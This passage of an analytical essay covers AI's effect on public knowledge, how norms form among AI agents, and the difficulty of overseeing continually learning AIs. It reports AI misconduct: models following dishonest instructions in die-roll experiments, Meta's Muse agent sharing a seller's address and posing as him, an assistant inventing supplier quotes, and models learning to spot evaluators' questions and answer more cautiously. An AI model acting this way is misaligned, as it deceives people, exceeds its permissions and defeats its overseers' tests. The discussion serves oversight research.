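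People kept asking each other for help on Reddit after ChatGPT launched. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that offer practical information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after the launch, posts in the information communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent. AI-written posts were too few to hide even the smallest decline that earlier work had reported for Reddit.

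Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already diverging. This is a good reason to be wary of the early 25 percent estimate, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI caused Stack Overflow's later decline. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, and the site's later decline was much faster than its earlier drift.

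The kind of question that disappears matters, as well as how many disappear. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted Python programming questions on Stack Overflow by difficulty. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had dropped from about a third to under 7 percent, while the share of advanced ones had risen from 15 to 54 percent. They conclude that AI is eroding easy knowledge first and that harder knowledge persists.

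Those shares are of a rapidly falling total, which makes them too reassuring. If they held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by roughly 90 percent, from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* reports a more hopeful finding by Sharma and Li, that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent after ChatGPT appeared. But their data end in 2023, before most of the fall.

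Stack Overflow still has about 36 million answers, although users now post fewer new questions. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that the reasoning may have moved to places researchers can't observe, such as private chats and company wikis. In that case people are still thinking, but the public stock loses their contributions because outsiders can't find or check them.

They propose testing whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where public contributions have dried up. Programming is the obvious place to look, and there AI has kept improving even though people have largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow. The archive may not be old enough yet to cause trouble, or AI developers may have found a substitute in their users' conversations.

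Wikipedia has lost less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, estimates that people viewed about 8 percent fewer pages in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper about Wikipedia, cites an outside firm's estimate that visits fell by 23 percent between 2022 and 2025. Bots that imitate human readers make exact figures hard to get, but the foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) concludes that human readership is falling, particularly because fewer people arrive from search engines.

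AI summaries in search results seem to be one cause. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, though Google disputes the measure. The Signpost's article puts more weight on younger people's habit of scrolling through fragments instead of searching for articles, and treats AI as speeding up the change.

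Losing readers matters for the public stock because some readers become editors. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026), the total number of active editors kept falling and new account registrations dropped steeply, although two sister projects, the media library Commons and the database Wikidata, gained some active editors.

### Where a lesson goes when an AI learns it

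So far, people have done most of the learning that adds to the public stock of knowledge. If AIs learn on the job, more of it will happen inside individual AIs. Suppose a repair company's AI handles forty call-outs and notices that one model of oven keeps failing because of a faulty seal. A human engineer who noticed this might mention it to a friend at another firm, take it to the next job or post it online. The AI would do none of these things unless somebody arranged it.

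The company could keep the lesson private. This exposes the least about its customers, although the provider hosting the AI may still hold the records. But every other repair company then has to discover the faulty seal for itself, and if this company closes and deletes the instance, the lesson is lost. In the model's terms, the AI's experience raises $a$ and adds nothing to $X$.

Or the provider could pool what its customers' instances learn. Any repair company using that provider would then benefit, possibly without knowing where the advice came from. Providers have reason to push for this. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that they may subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who don't.

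Pooled knowledge isn't public, since people outside the pool can't inspect it and people inside may see only the advice it leads to. In their model, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into "islands" that share general knowledge internally but not with each other, and each provider's customers could be one island. In the earlier example with the moderately accurate AI, 76 percent of decisions succeeded when everyone shared one pool. If three equal providers kept separate pools, the figure would drop to 65 percent.

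One enormous pool of knowledge may also have problems. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's data improves their learning across a broad range of conditions. AIs that draw on local or specialised data improve learning in all the conditions the researchers studied, and replacing them with one global AI makes people worse informed about at least one topic. A model that changes every day, as Patel imagines, might therefore pool knowledge badly, while a shared pool limited to a subject such as oven repair could do better.

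Pooling lessons across firms gives customers less privacy than keeping each firm's lessons separate, because the provider has to use material from customers' sessions. Combining thousands of sessions may hide an ordinary detail, but a rare one can still stand out. If only one restaurant in town has a certain oven, a lesson about repairing that oven could identify the restaurant. Pooling might also reveal one repair company's methods to its competitors.

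Publishing would help the public stock most. Someone with no AI could read about the faulty seal, and the manufacturer could dispute the claim. But publishing also carries the greatest privacy risk, since a company can't take back a detail once others have copied it. Removing names may not help much, because "a fish supplier who drops his prices on Mondays" would still identify the supplier to every restaurant he serves.

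But a company can publish a lesson without publishing the sessions behind it. The knowledge that helps the most strangers is often general rather than context-specific, and therefore the least personal. A report of a faulty oven seal, for example, doesn't need to identify the oven's owner. Medicine is harder, because a report of a rare drug reaction may be valuable to other doctors because only one patient has had it, and the details that make the report useful could also identify that patient.

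An assistant could make publishing easy by drafting a short public note after it solves a problem and asking its owner to approve it. The owner would still have little to gain from helping competitors, and somebody would have to check the notes. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT appeared. A site that accepted notes from billions of instances would probably have to rely on people or other AIs to try the fixes and report which ones worked.

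## Social norms: how many differing agents could unsettle them

People who swap repair tips online follow unwritten rules, such as thanking whoever helped and reporting whether the fix worked. Most dealings between strangers depend on rules like these. Such rules could weaken if billions of AI agents, each with habits learned from its own experience, book tables, sell keyboards and answer messages for their owners.

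### Conventions, norms, laws and habits

In the restaurateur's town, "a table at eight" means that the guests sit down at eight, but in another town it might mean that they arrive at half past. Either meaning works as long as the guests and the kitchen share it. David Lewis calls this kind of arrangement a convention. It settles a situation in which people do best by matching each other and could match in more than one way. Each person follows it because they expect the others to, and would have followed the alternative if everyone else had.

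The restaurateur also expects guests to cancel a table they no longer want. Unlike the meaning of "eight", this social norm requires something guests might rather skip, since an empty table costs him money and costs them nothing. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect enough others to follow it, and believe that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't.

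A law doesn't depend on these expectations, because courts or officials enforce it. If a guest agreed to pay £20 for not turning up, the restaurateur can claim the money even if everyone else in town skips their bookings. A habit doesn't depend on other people at all. The photographer always asks for the window table, and would do so even if no other guest did.

The difference between a convention and a norm matters when interpreting the evidence on AIs. A convention can survive without punishment, because nobody gains by being the only person who thinks "eight" means half past eight. Norms usually need punishment to survive, because somebody is always tempted to break them.

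### How agents could weaken a norm

A norm like cancelling a restaurant booking you won't use seems to hold only if the owner can roughly predict what guests will do, someone notices when a guest breaks the rule, disapproval bothers that guest, and behaviour changes slowly enough for people to adjust their expectations.

Agents with different acquired habits could weaken all four. One guest's agent might always cancel and another's might never do so, so the restaurateur can't predict one agent's behavior from another's. When a table stays empty, he can't tell whether the guest forgot or the agent booked three restaurants and kept one. If he calls to complain, the agent may answer instead of the guest. And if the agent keeps learning, what he learned about it last month may no longer be true.

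A simple inequality shows how noticing and disapproval work together. Someone who is tempted to break the norm will still keep it if

$$v s > g,$$

where $v$ is the chance that others notice the breach and know who did it, $s$ is how much their disapproval hurts, and $g$ is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a guest would save £5 worth of trouble by not cancelling, has a one in five chance of an angry phone call, and would pay £40 to avoid one. The expected cost of £8 is more than the gain, so the guest cancels. If an agent takes the angry call and the guest only sees a line about it in a summary, $s$ might fall to £4 and the expected cost to 80p. These numbers are invented, and plenty of people would cancel anyway because they think it is right.

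The argument also assumes that agents would unsettle norms because they differ from one another. If a billion identical agents would unsettle norms just as badly, the problem may be serious, but the differences between agents don't cause it.

### Groups of AIs readily agree on conventions

Laboratory experiments give some reason to think that agents can become predictable to each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so by about the fifteenth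 round. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from 26 letters also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When the choices were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 initially picked each about half the time. The bias came from how they reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, but an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many turns, this imbalance pushed groups towards M. A developer would not have detected the bias by testing one fresh agent.

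Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2 percent of the group (one agent out of 48) and 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 percent. In one case, Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any of these added agents.

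All the agents in a group ran on the same model and began with no history, so the experiment doesn't show what agents with different histories would do. It also tested only conventions. No agent could gain by departing from the group's convention, and agents couldn't punish each other.

A less controlled case comes from a public wiki. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit the wiki from inside their closed test environments, and began leaving each other notes. Each agent worked for only an hour or so and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, followed 17 small conventions in these notes, such as whether to write "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If a share $\rho$ of the examples already on a page used form A, the next agent used A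 with a probability of about

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho.$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance that the agent writes A whatever the page shows, and $\mu_B$ is the same chance for the rival form, B. For terms coined on the wiki, the two chances summed to only 0.09 on average, so agents mostly copied what they saw. For habits the model already had, such as its use of capital letters, they summed to 0.28. As a result, each page was fairly consistent in itself but different from the others. When a page and the latest edits elsewhere favored different forms, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time.

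These agents readily adopted local conventions, but they had almost no history of their own that might have led them to do otherwise. When an agent had already used one form and then read a page that used the other, it switched to the page's form 77 percent of the time for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", but only about half the time for the other conventions. If an hour of its own history influences an agent that much, a year with one owner might influence it a good deal more.

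### Whether agents on Moltbook formed norms

The agents on Moltbook, the social network for AIs described earlier, could object to each other's behaviour, so their interactions can be used to study norms as well as conventions. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), an early study, covered 39,026 posts. About 18 percent contained instructions, and these drew proportionally more warnings in reply than other posts. But the study identified warnings by searching for words like "unsafe" and "risky", which may appear in replies to a post about running a program just because of the subject.

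*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 189 Moltbook communities with at least 100 posts each. In 130 of them, an AI judge found at least one recurring kind of post that looked like a clear norm. Recurring posts are weak evidence of norms, since agents that run on similar models and follow the same instruction file would produce them even without norms.

The complaints Feng and colleagues found are better evidence. Agents flooded Moltbook with machine-readable posts that created units of a digital token called mbc-20. In communities that had nothing to do with tokens, other agents wrote 886 different posts about the flood, and 305 of these were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the tokens but received none of the spam. Some agents were therefore at least voicing a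 view about how others should behave, which is part of what Bicchieri's definition requires.

*Form Without Function*, which covers 1.3 million posts, finds no evidence that agents enforced community norms, and reports that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. It also reports that 91 percent of those who posted never returned to their own threads, so a spamming agent would rarely have seen a complaint left under its post, let alone changed its behavior. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents sometimes push back on risky instructions, but not consistently.

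Platform rules had much more effect. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions fell from about 33 to 4. Advice to upvote good posts did little. After upvoting became a step in the agents' checklist, the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. In the terms used above, Moltbook had something like law but very few norms.

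Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learned from approval. They compared each agent's next batch of posts with its earlier popular and unpopular ones. The new posts moved no closer to the popular ones than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the posts' scores. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either. These tests measure what agents wrote about and how they wrote, but an agent could obey a norm without changing its subject. The results don't fully agree with those of Feng and colleagues, who found some change after an agent's most popular post.

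Moltbook provides limited evidence for several reasons. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that a person with the right access key could post as any agent, and reports that some of the most widely shared posts came from human marketing accounts or never existed. *Governance by Design* (2026) warns that much of the research is unreviewed, and cites a success rate of only 6.7 percent when agents tried to cooperate on tasks. The studies also disagree about whether the agents had lasting memories. An agent can't learn a norm from corrections it forgets, so a population of continual learners might learn norms better. It might also learn them worse, if *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) is right that Moltbook agents responded much more to their personality files than to each other. In that case, complaints about an agent's behavior would need to go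 to its owner.

Activity on Moltbook supports the worry about speed. On 9 February 2026, agents published 356,389 token posts, 96 percent of everything posted that day. People can hardly form expectations about a practice that takes over a community within a day.

### Cheating through an AI

Norms also rely on people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats, and delegation may weaken that reluctance. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments across four studies. In the main task, people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the result themselves, while others had a machine report it and directed the machine by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. In a later study, participants could write instructions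 in ordinary language.

People asked for more cheating when they could choose examples or set a goal instead of spelling it out. According to a digest by the Russian academy RANEPA (2025), 95 percent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, compared with 12 to 16 percent under at least one form of delegation. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effects also appeared when delegation was compulsory, so they weren't only due to dishonest people choosing to delegate.

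Köbis and colleagues found that AI models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't stop it. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may refuse more often.

Setting a goal is close to how people use a personal agent. A guest who tells an agent to "get us a good table on Friday" hasn't asked it to book three tables and leave two empty, and may never find out if it does. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will grow as people delegate more. That is a reasonable guess, but the die game leaves out people like the restaurateur, who can respond by refusing the next booking.

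Other experiments are more encouraging. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made behavior more prosocial in a game where a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a likely loss. It also cites older work in which people who delegated to other people chose whoever would give the least to charity or a stranger, so using a delegate to behave badly did not begin with AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed over about 41 percent of their decisions to an AI when their partners couldn't tell. Outcomes were no worse than when everybody knew they were dealing with a person (0.71 against 0.69 on an index of payoffs). Hidden delegation therefore doesn't always harm the other side, at least in short games.

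None of this research tested whether differences between people's AIs matter. The extra dishonesty in the die game came from how people gave instructions and from the models' tendency to follow them.

### Amazon, Resy and a keyboard for sale

Disputes over how agents should behave began within weeks of the first big launches. Amazon, citing its terms of service, blocked Meta's agent Muse from its site on 20 September 2026, twelve days after its release. Resy, an American restaurant booking platform, locked out users whose agents kept checking it for tables. One venture capitalist lost access after his agent, Instinct, a rival of Muse, contacted Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day", Hindustan Times reports, citing CNN.

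A person who checks three times a day for a cancelled restaurant table harms nobody. An agent that checks 200 times an hour makes 4,800 checks a day, the same number as 1,600 such people. The old norm didn't need a limit on how often to check, because people got bored before they checked too often.

Resy's response also shows that sanctions can still hurt an agent's owner, who could no longer book a table, even if the agent itself may not have minded the ban. This works when a business can connect an agent to its owner's account. It is harder on the phone, where Muse can call shops and restaurants for its user. Many businesses showed their disapproval by hanging up. Meta responded to this sanction by testing a system in which human contractors quietly placed some of the calls, which made the agent harder to recognise. It had enabled the test for half its employees before their objections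 led it to withdraw the feature for the time being.

In the third case, the agent dealt with a stranger. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Muse agreed a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer turned up late at night. Robb knew nothing about it. Meta told him he had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile, where his template for replies included the address. He had assumed Muse would check with him first. For another item, Muse seemed to suggest a price $100 below his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

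The buyer could see that somebody had broken a norm, since "I'm here" should mean that someone is there, but he had every reason to blame Robb. The two made amends, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps. This was a correction of sorts, but it happened only because a stranger had already been to his house.

### Number, speed or difference

These cases did not depend on differences between agents. Amazon blocked Muse as a product, regardless of what each copy had learned about its owner. Identical agents would have burdened Resy just as much, and perhaps more if they had all checked at the same moment. Robb's trouble came from a broad permission and poor judgement. Another seller with the same settings might have had a similar visit.

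Differences between agents could even help, because they make the group's behaviour easier to predict, although each agent is harder to predict. Suppose the restaurateur takes 100 bookings a night, and each has a 10 percent chance of being a no-show. If the agents behave independently, he will usually have between 4 and 16 no-shows, and can safely accept a few extra bookings. Now suppose all the agents follow one rule and abandon their bookings whenever the forecast mentions heavy rain, which happens one night in ten. The average is still 10 no-shows a night, but everyone comes on nine nights out of ten and nobody comes on the other.

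In another situation, variety among agents could destroy a norm. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on the spread of people's thresholds for joining in. Imagine 100 agents, one of which never cancels unwanted table bookings. Each of the other 99 cancels until a certain number of others aren't cancelling, then stops too. If that number is 20 for all of them, the norm survives. But if it is 1 for one agent, 2 for the next, and so on up to 99, the agent that never cancels sets off the first, those two set off the next, and soon nobody cancels. The norm collapses in the second group even though its average threshold, 50, is much higher. If the lowest threshold were 2 instead of 1, the collapse would never start.

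This requires agents to see what other agents do, which they can't on most booking platforms. It could matter more where agents share notes about which norms they broke without being penalized.

To separate these causes, researchers could take two groups of agents with the same model, size and speed, give one group a single shared history and the other many different ones, and count how often each breaks a local rule. None of the studies described here did this. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, call for a field to take on such questions. They borrow from an old debate in psychology about whether character or circumstances explain what people do, and argue that researchers have to study both together for groups of AIs. Their model of how an agent's state changes resembles the update rule given earlier for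 a single instance, but adds a separate term for what the agent receives from other agents, which depends on all of their states. Testing one agent alone leaves out that term, which matters because the bias in the letter experiment appeared only once agents began to react to each other.

Ferrarotti and colleagues also want researchers to use methods that can tell cause from coincidence, measures of how information spreads between agents, and a "sociology of machines" that doesn't assume AIs behave like people. They warn that this work would be difficult, partly because when agents learn from each other, it becomes hard to trace where a bad habit began or who should answer for it.

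### How norms might adapt

Social norms have adapted to new technologies before. When mobile phones spread, people gradually learned to silence them in cinemas and take calls outside. They could also come to regard making five simultaneous bookings as rude, whether a person or an agent does it. But the owner of a ringing phone was in the room and could see that others were annoyed, while an agent's owner may not see how people react to what it does. A company can also change what millions of agents do with one update, while a custom may take years to form.

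A more practical hope is that agents could learn to read local norms. The wiki agents did so without instruction, at least for trivial matters of wording. Moltbook suggests rules about conduct need to be more explicit. A restaurant could publish a short list for agents: one booking per party per evening, no more than one check an hour, cancel by noon. Developers could train their models to look for such lists and follow them. After a year with an impatient owner, an instance might still learn that ignoring them gets better results, for the reasons covered in the section on how values change after release.

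Clear rules would also help if businesses use machines to police bookings. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could overstate a die roll and risk a penalty. Roughly 40 to 60 percent cheated in every condition, but they cheated by larger amounts when a machine checked them under vague rules than when its rules were transparent.

The third reply is that variety among agents may be a good thing. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers shouldn't assume everyone will converge on one set of values. They proposed treating lasting disagreement as normal and having AIs adapt to the customs of each community, with many centres of authority instead of one. A single global standard for politeness would suit some places badly. If guests in one town think it considerate to confirm a booking twice and guests in another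 find it pushy, their agents should differ.

This is a good argument for agents that differ between communities, but a weaker one for agents that differ between owners in the same community. The restaurateur's neighbours can share a rule about cancellations that people elsewhere would find odd, but they can't each have their own rule. An agent that leaves tables empty because it has learned to serve its owner's convenience isn't expressing a local culture.

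### One norm for everybody

The opposite danger is that linked agents settle on one bad norm and hold everybody to it. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study harms that arise when many agents interact and that can affect a large part of society. One of their two scenarios, on social welfare, connects norms that emerge among AI agents with what they call implicit social scoring, a way of rating people that nobody officially set up.

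Something similar could happen with restaurants. Suppose a booking agent notices that guests who ask about wheelchair access often cancel. They cancel because the restaurant has steps, but the agent records only that they are unreliable and starts offering them worse times. Agents at other restaurants read the note and do the same. Their own records then seem to confirm that these guests are unreliable, because guests with poor slots cancel more often. Before long, wheelchair users can't get an eight o'clock table anywhere in town. No owner chose this, and the guests have nobody in particular to complain to.

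Such a rule could be hard to remove. In the letter experiment, groups kept an established convention indefinitely unless something disturbed it, and some switched only when dissenters made up two-thirds of the group. On the wiki, whoever wrote first strongly influenced what everyone wrote later. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a human group usually includes people who remember what the group did before a convention formed. The wiki had no such members because every agent was about an hour old.

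Agents with long and separate histories could fill that role. An agent that has spent years booking tables for a wheelchair user would have a record of dozens of evenings when its owner turned up on time. The agent could use that record to contradict the note, provided the other agents gave it any weight.

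## Human oversight of AIs that keep changing

The booking agents that deny wheelchair users eight o'clock tables could keep doing so until somebody found out and stopped them. Human oversight involves knowing what an AI does, judging it, correcting it and answering for any harm.

Any one of these can fail while the others work. Suppose the restaurateur's assistant starts inventing rival quotes. The restaurateur might never open the emails, or he might read them and think the quotes are real. He might realise they are fake but fail to find the note that leads the assistant to write them. Even if he fixes everything, the fish supplier who cut his prices might have nobody to claim the money from.

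Overseeing a population of assistants is also different from overseeing one. The restaurateur knows his trade and can check his own assistant by reading its emails. A company with a billion assistants needs to know how many of them invent quotes, whether that number is rising, and whether they are learning to do this from each other. An average across the population can hide one assistant that cheats a fish supplier. Even if every owner is happy with their own assistant, the assistants together can do something that none of the owners would accept.

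### How a test result expires

When a developer tests a frozen model and then releases it, users get the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what changes if the model keeps learning. Before release, testers check whether CodeBot will write malware, how much it can help someone exploit known software weaknesses, and whether its own code is secure. CodeBot passes, but after release its weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

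Six months later, the test results could be wrong in three ways, even if no user is malicious. CodeBot may have learned more about attacking software from security researchers who discuss the subject for good reasons. It may refuse less often, because many people who argue with a refusal are honest and just want to finish their work, so a system that learns from satisfied users will learn to give way. Or it may have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to answer them more cautiously, in which case even a new test would mislead.

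According to the article, such a test result has a "half-life". Suppose an instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of changing so much that it would fail a test it had passed. The chance that any one instance had changed this much would take nearly 580 years to reach one-half, so the owner of a single instance could reasonably ignore it. But among a billion instances, about 100,000 would fail the test after the first month.

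CodeBot seems to be one shared model that learns from all its users, so testers could at least retest the current version. If every user had a separate CodeBot, there would be no single current version to test. The article excludes assistants that only store notes, because a person can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Notes are therefore much easier to correct, but they can also make a test result out of date. The coding agent described earlier refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes, even though its weights hadn't changed.

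Ideally, developers would retest a system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user. A system that learns from everything could also learn from its tests, and get better at passing them without getting safer. Testers can avoid that by switching off learning during the test, but they would still have a billion instances to test.

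### The arithmetic of human review

Five minutes a month is not much time to review an assistant that may send hundreds of messages. For a billion instances, it would still take

$$\frac{10^9 \times 5\ \text{minutes}}{160 \times 60\ \text{minutes}} \approx 520{,}000$$

full-time reviewers, each working 160 hours a month.

Checking a random sample is far cheaper. If a share $q$ of instances has some fault, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

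$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If 1 in 10,000 instances has a fault, a random sample of about 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty instance. Sixteen people could review that many in a month.

But if 1 in 10,000 of a billion instances has a fault, 100,000 instances have it, and the sample would include only about three of them. With a frozen model, finding three would be enough, because every copy has the same fault and one repair fixes them all. With instances that have changed separately, the reviewers would learn that the fault exists but not which other 99,997 instances have it. Those instances might also have acquired it in different ways and need different repairs.

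The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise the fault. If they miss half the cases, they need to review twice as many instances. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, explains why misses are likely and calls the problem oversight saturation. People who check a lot of automated work start to trust it too much, and after many requests for approval, they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills to spot mistakes. All of this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

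Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. Software could approve minor, easily reversed actions, leaving people to review the rest. They also recommend adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. This seems especially useful, because a 99 percent approval rate could mean either that the agents rarely make mistakes or that the reviewers have stopped reading what they approve.

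One objection to the figure of 520,000 is that a billion personal assistants would have about a billion owners, most of whom could spend five minutes a month checking them. Owners also know better than any hired reviewer what they wanted, so they are well placed to notice mistakes that hurt them, such as a keyboard offered at $100 below the minimum price. They are much worse placed to notice harm to other people, and may have little desire to. The restaurateur, for example, benefits from the invented quotes as long as the supplier believes them.

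### Choosing which instances to check

A drift limit is one way to narrow the search. The CodeBot article proposes that regulators require a learning system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated, and that going too far should automatically trigger a new evaluation. In the notation used earlier, a company could put the same $m$ questions to an instance every month and compute

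$$D_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(p(\cdot \mid z_t, x_i),\; p(\cdot \mid z_0, x_i)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the instance's state at release, $z_t$ is its state now, and $d$ measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. It would retest the instance whenever $D_t$ passed the limit. The comparison has to be with the version at release. If the company compared each month only with the month before, an instance could change completely in small steps without ever triggering a test.

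How much an assistant has changed is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, though. One that has learned about the restaurateur's suppliers, staff and sleeping habits may have changed a lot without doing anything wrong. Another that has learned only to invent quotes may have hardly changed. The company would therefore need to ask questions that test for the specific harms it fears, and it would miss any harm it hadn't thought of.

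False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the check catches all 100,000 faulty instances but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones. That would produce about 10 million false alarms, and only one alarm in a hundred would be real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 5,300 people, a hundredth of the original number, but they would spend nearly all their time on assistants with nothing wrong, and reviewers doing that kind of work tend to stop looking.

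AIs could do much of this reviewing, and developers already often use one language model to judge another's work. The main problem is that the judge may share the blind spots of the system it judges. If two AI judges each miss 10 percent of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 percent, or 1,000 of the 100,000 faulty instances. If they miss the same faults, 10,000 still get through. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as described earlier, so the true figure is probably in between. Reid and colleagues add that judges can be sycophantic, and that an AI trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

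A monitor also has to keep up with changes in the AI it monitors. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers tune today's monitors to the released version of a model. As an instance learns, such a monitor may flag things the instance now handles well, or miss new kinds of failure. Letting the monitor learn too would help, but then somebody would need to oversee the monitor.

A third approach is to examine the inside of the network. The CodeBot article compares today's tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. If researchers knew which features of a network make it refuse harmful requests, they could check those features, say 50 of them, after each batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might also see the refusal mechanism weaken before the AI's behaviour changed.

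Current methods for mapping a network assume that it doesn't change, and according to the article, nobody has mature methods for tracking features as a model learns. Storage-based learning presents a different problem. The weights don't change, so the mechanisms that restrain the model remain intact, but a stored note may lead the model not to use them. Checking the weights alone would have found nothing wrong with the coding agent whose refusals fell by almost half. Researchers would have to monitor which features were active while the model read its notes.

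In January 2026 the article described its policy proposals, including drift limits, as not fully developed. Of the three approaches, only AI judges are in wide use.

### Forecasting how an instance will change

Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to study the whole course of an instance's development, an approach called trajectory evaluation. In the first of its two stages, before release, testers run many copies of the system through long simulated lives in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some copies get experiences the testers have scripted, including hostile ones. Others interact with simulated users who react to what the copies do, and others choose for themselves what to do next. At regular intervals, the testers pause learning, measure what each copy can do and tends to do, and then let it continue.

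The second stage uses these records to train a predictive monitor. Each record pairs an instance's state and its next experiences with how it behaved afterwards, so training the monitor is an ordinary prediction problem. After release, the monitor would estimate how a real instance's behavior is likely to change. For example, it might warn that an assistant whose owner praises every discount has a 30 percent chance of inventing quotes by the summer. It should also report when an instance is becoming hard to predict.

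Little of this exists so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a few benchmarks for narrow tasks and one forecasting model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single chat. The repeated tests of the customer-service agent described earlier were in effect a small trajectory evaluation. The agent's behaviour was steady until it suddenly collapsed, so a forecast based only on the early rounds would probably have been wrong.

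That sort of sudden change relates to the first of two obstacles that Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss, sensitivity to small changes. Suppose two nearly identical instances differ by a tiny amount $\delta_0$, and the difference grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$. If a difference of size $\Delta$ is large enough to matter, forecasts are useful only up to about

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

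If small differences in an instance's state double every week, and testers can measure that state to within a thousandth of the smallest difference that matters, they can forecast about ten weeks ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only ten more weeks. Weather forecasters face the same kind of limit, even though they understand the physics well.

The other obstacle is that an instance might settle into a pattern of behaviour that never came up in the sandbox. Oversight would be easier if there were only a few such patterns, but testers would still have to find them. Even if 1,000 simulated lives all end well, by the sampling formula about 3 in 1,000 could still end badly, or 3 million out of a billion. Even this assumes that the simulated lives resemble real ones. An owner who keeps approving a bad habit may also make it harder to break.

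Testers can't rule out either obstacle by running more simulations. A simulation can show that a system is sensitive to small differences, if two similar instances drift far apart, or that it can end badly, if one run does. But to prove that neither can happen, testers would have to know every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this, but argue that how often the problems occur is an empirical question. They recommend starting with today's memory systems, where mistakes do less harm.

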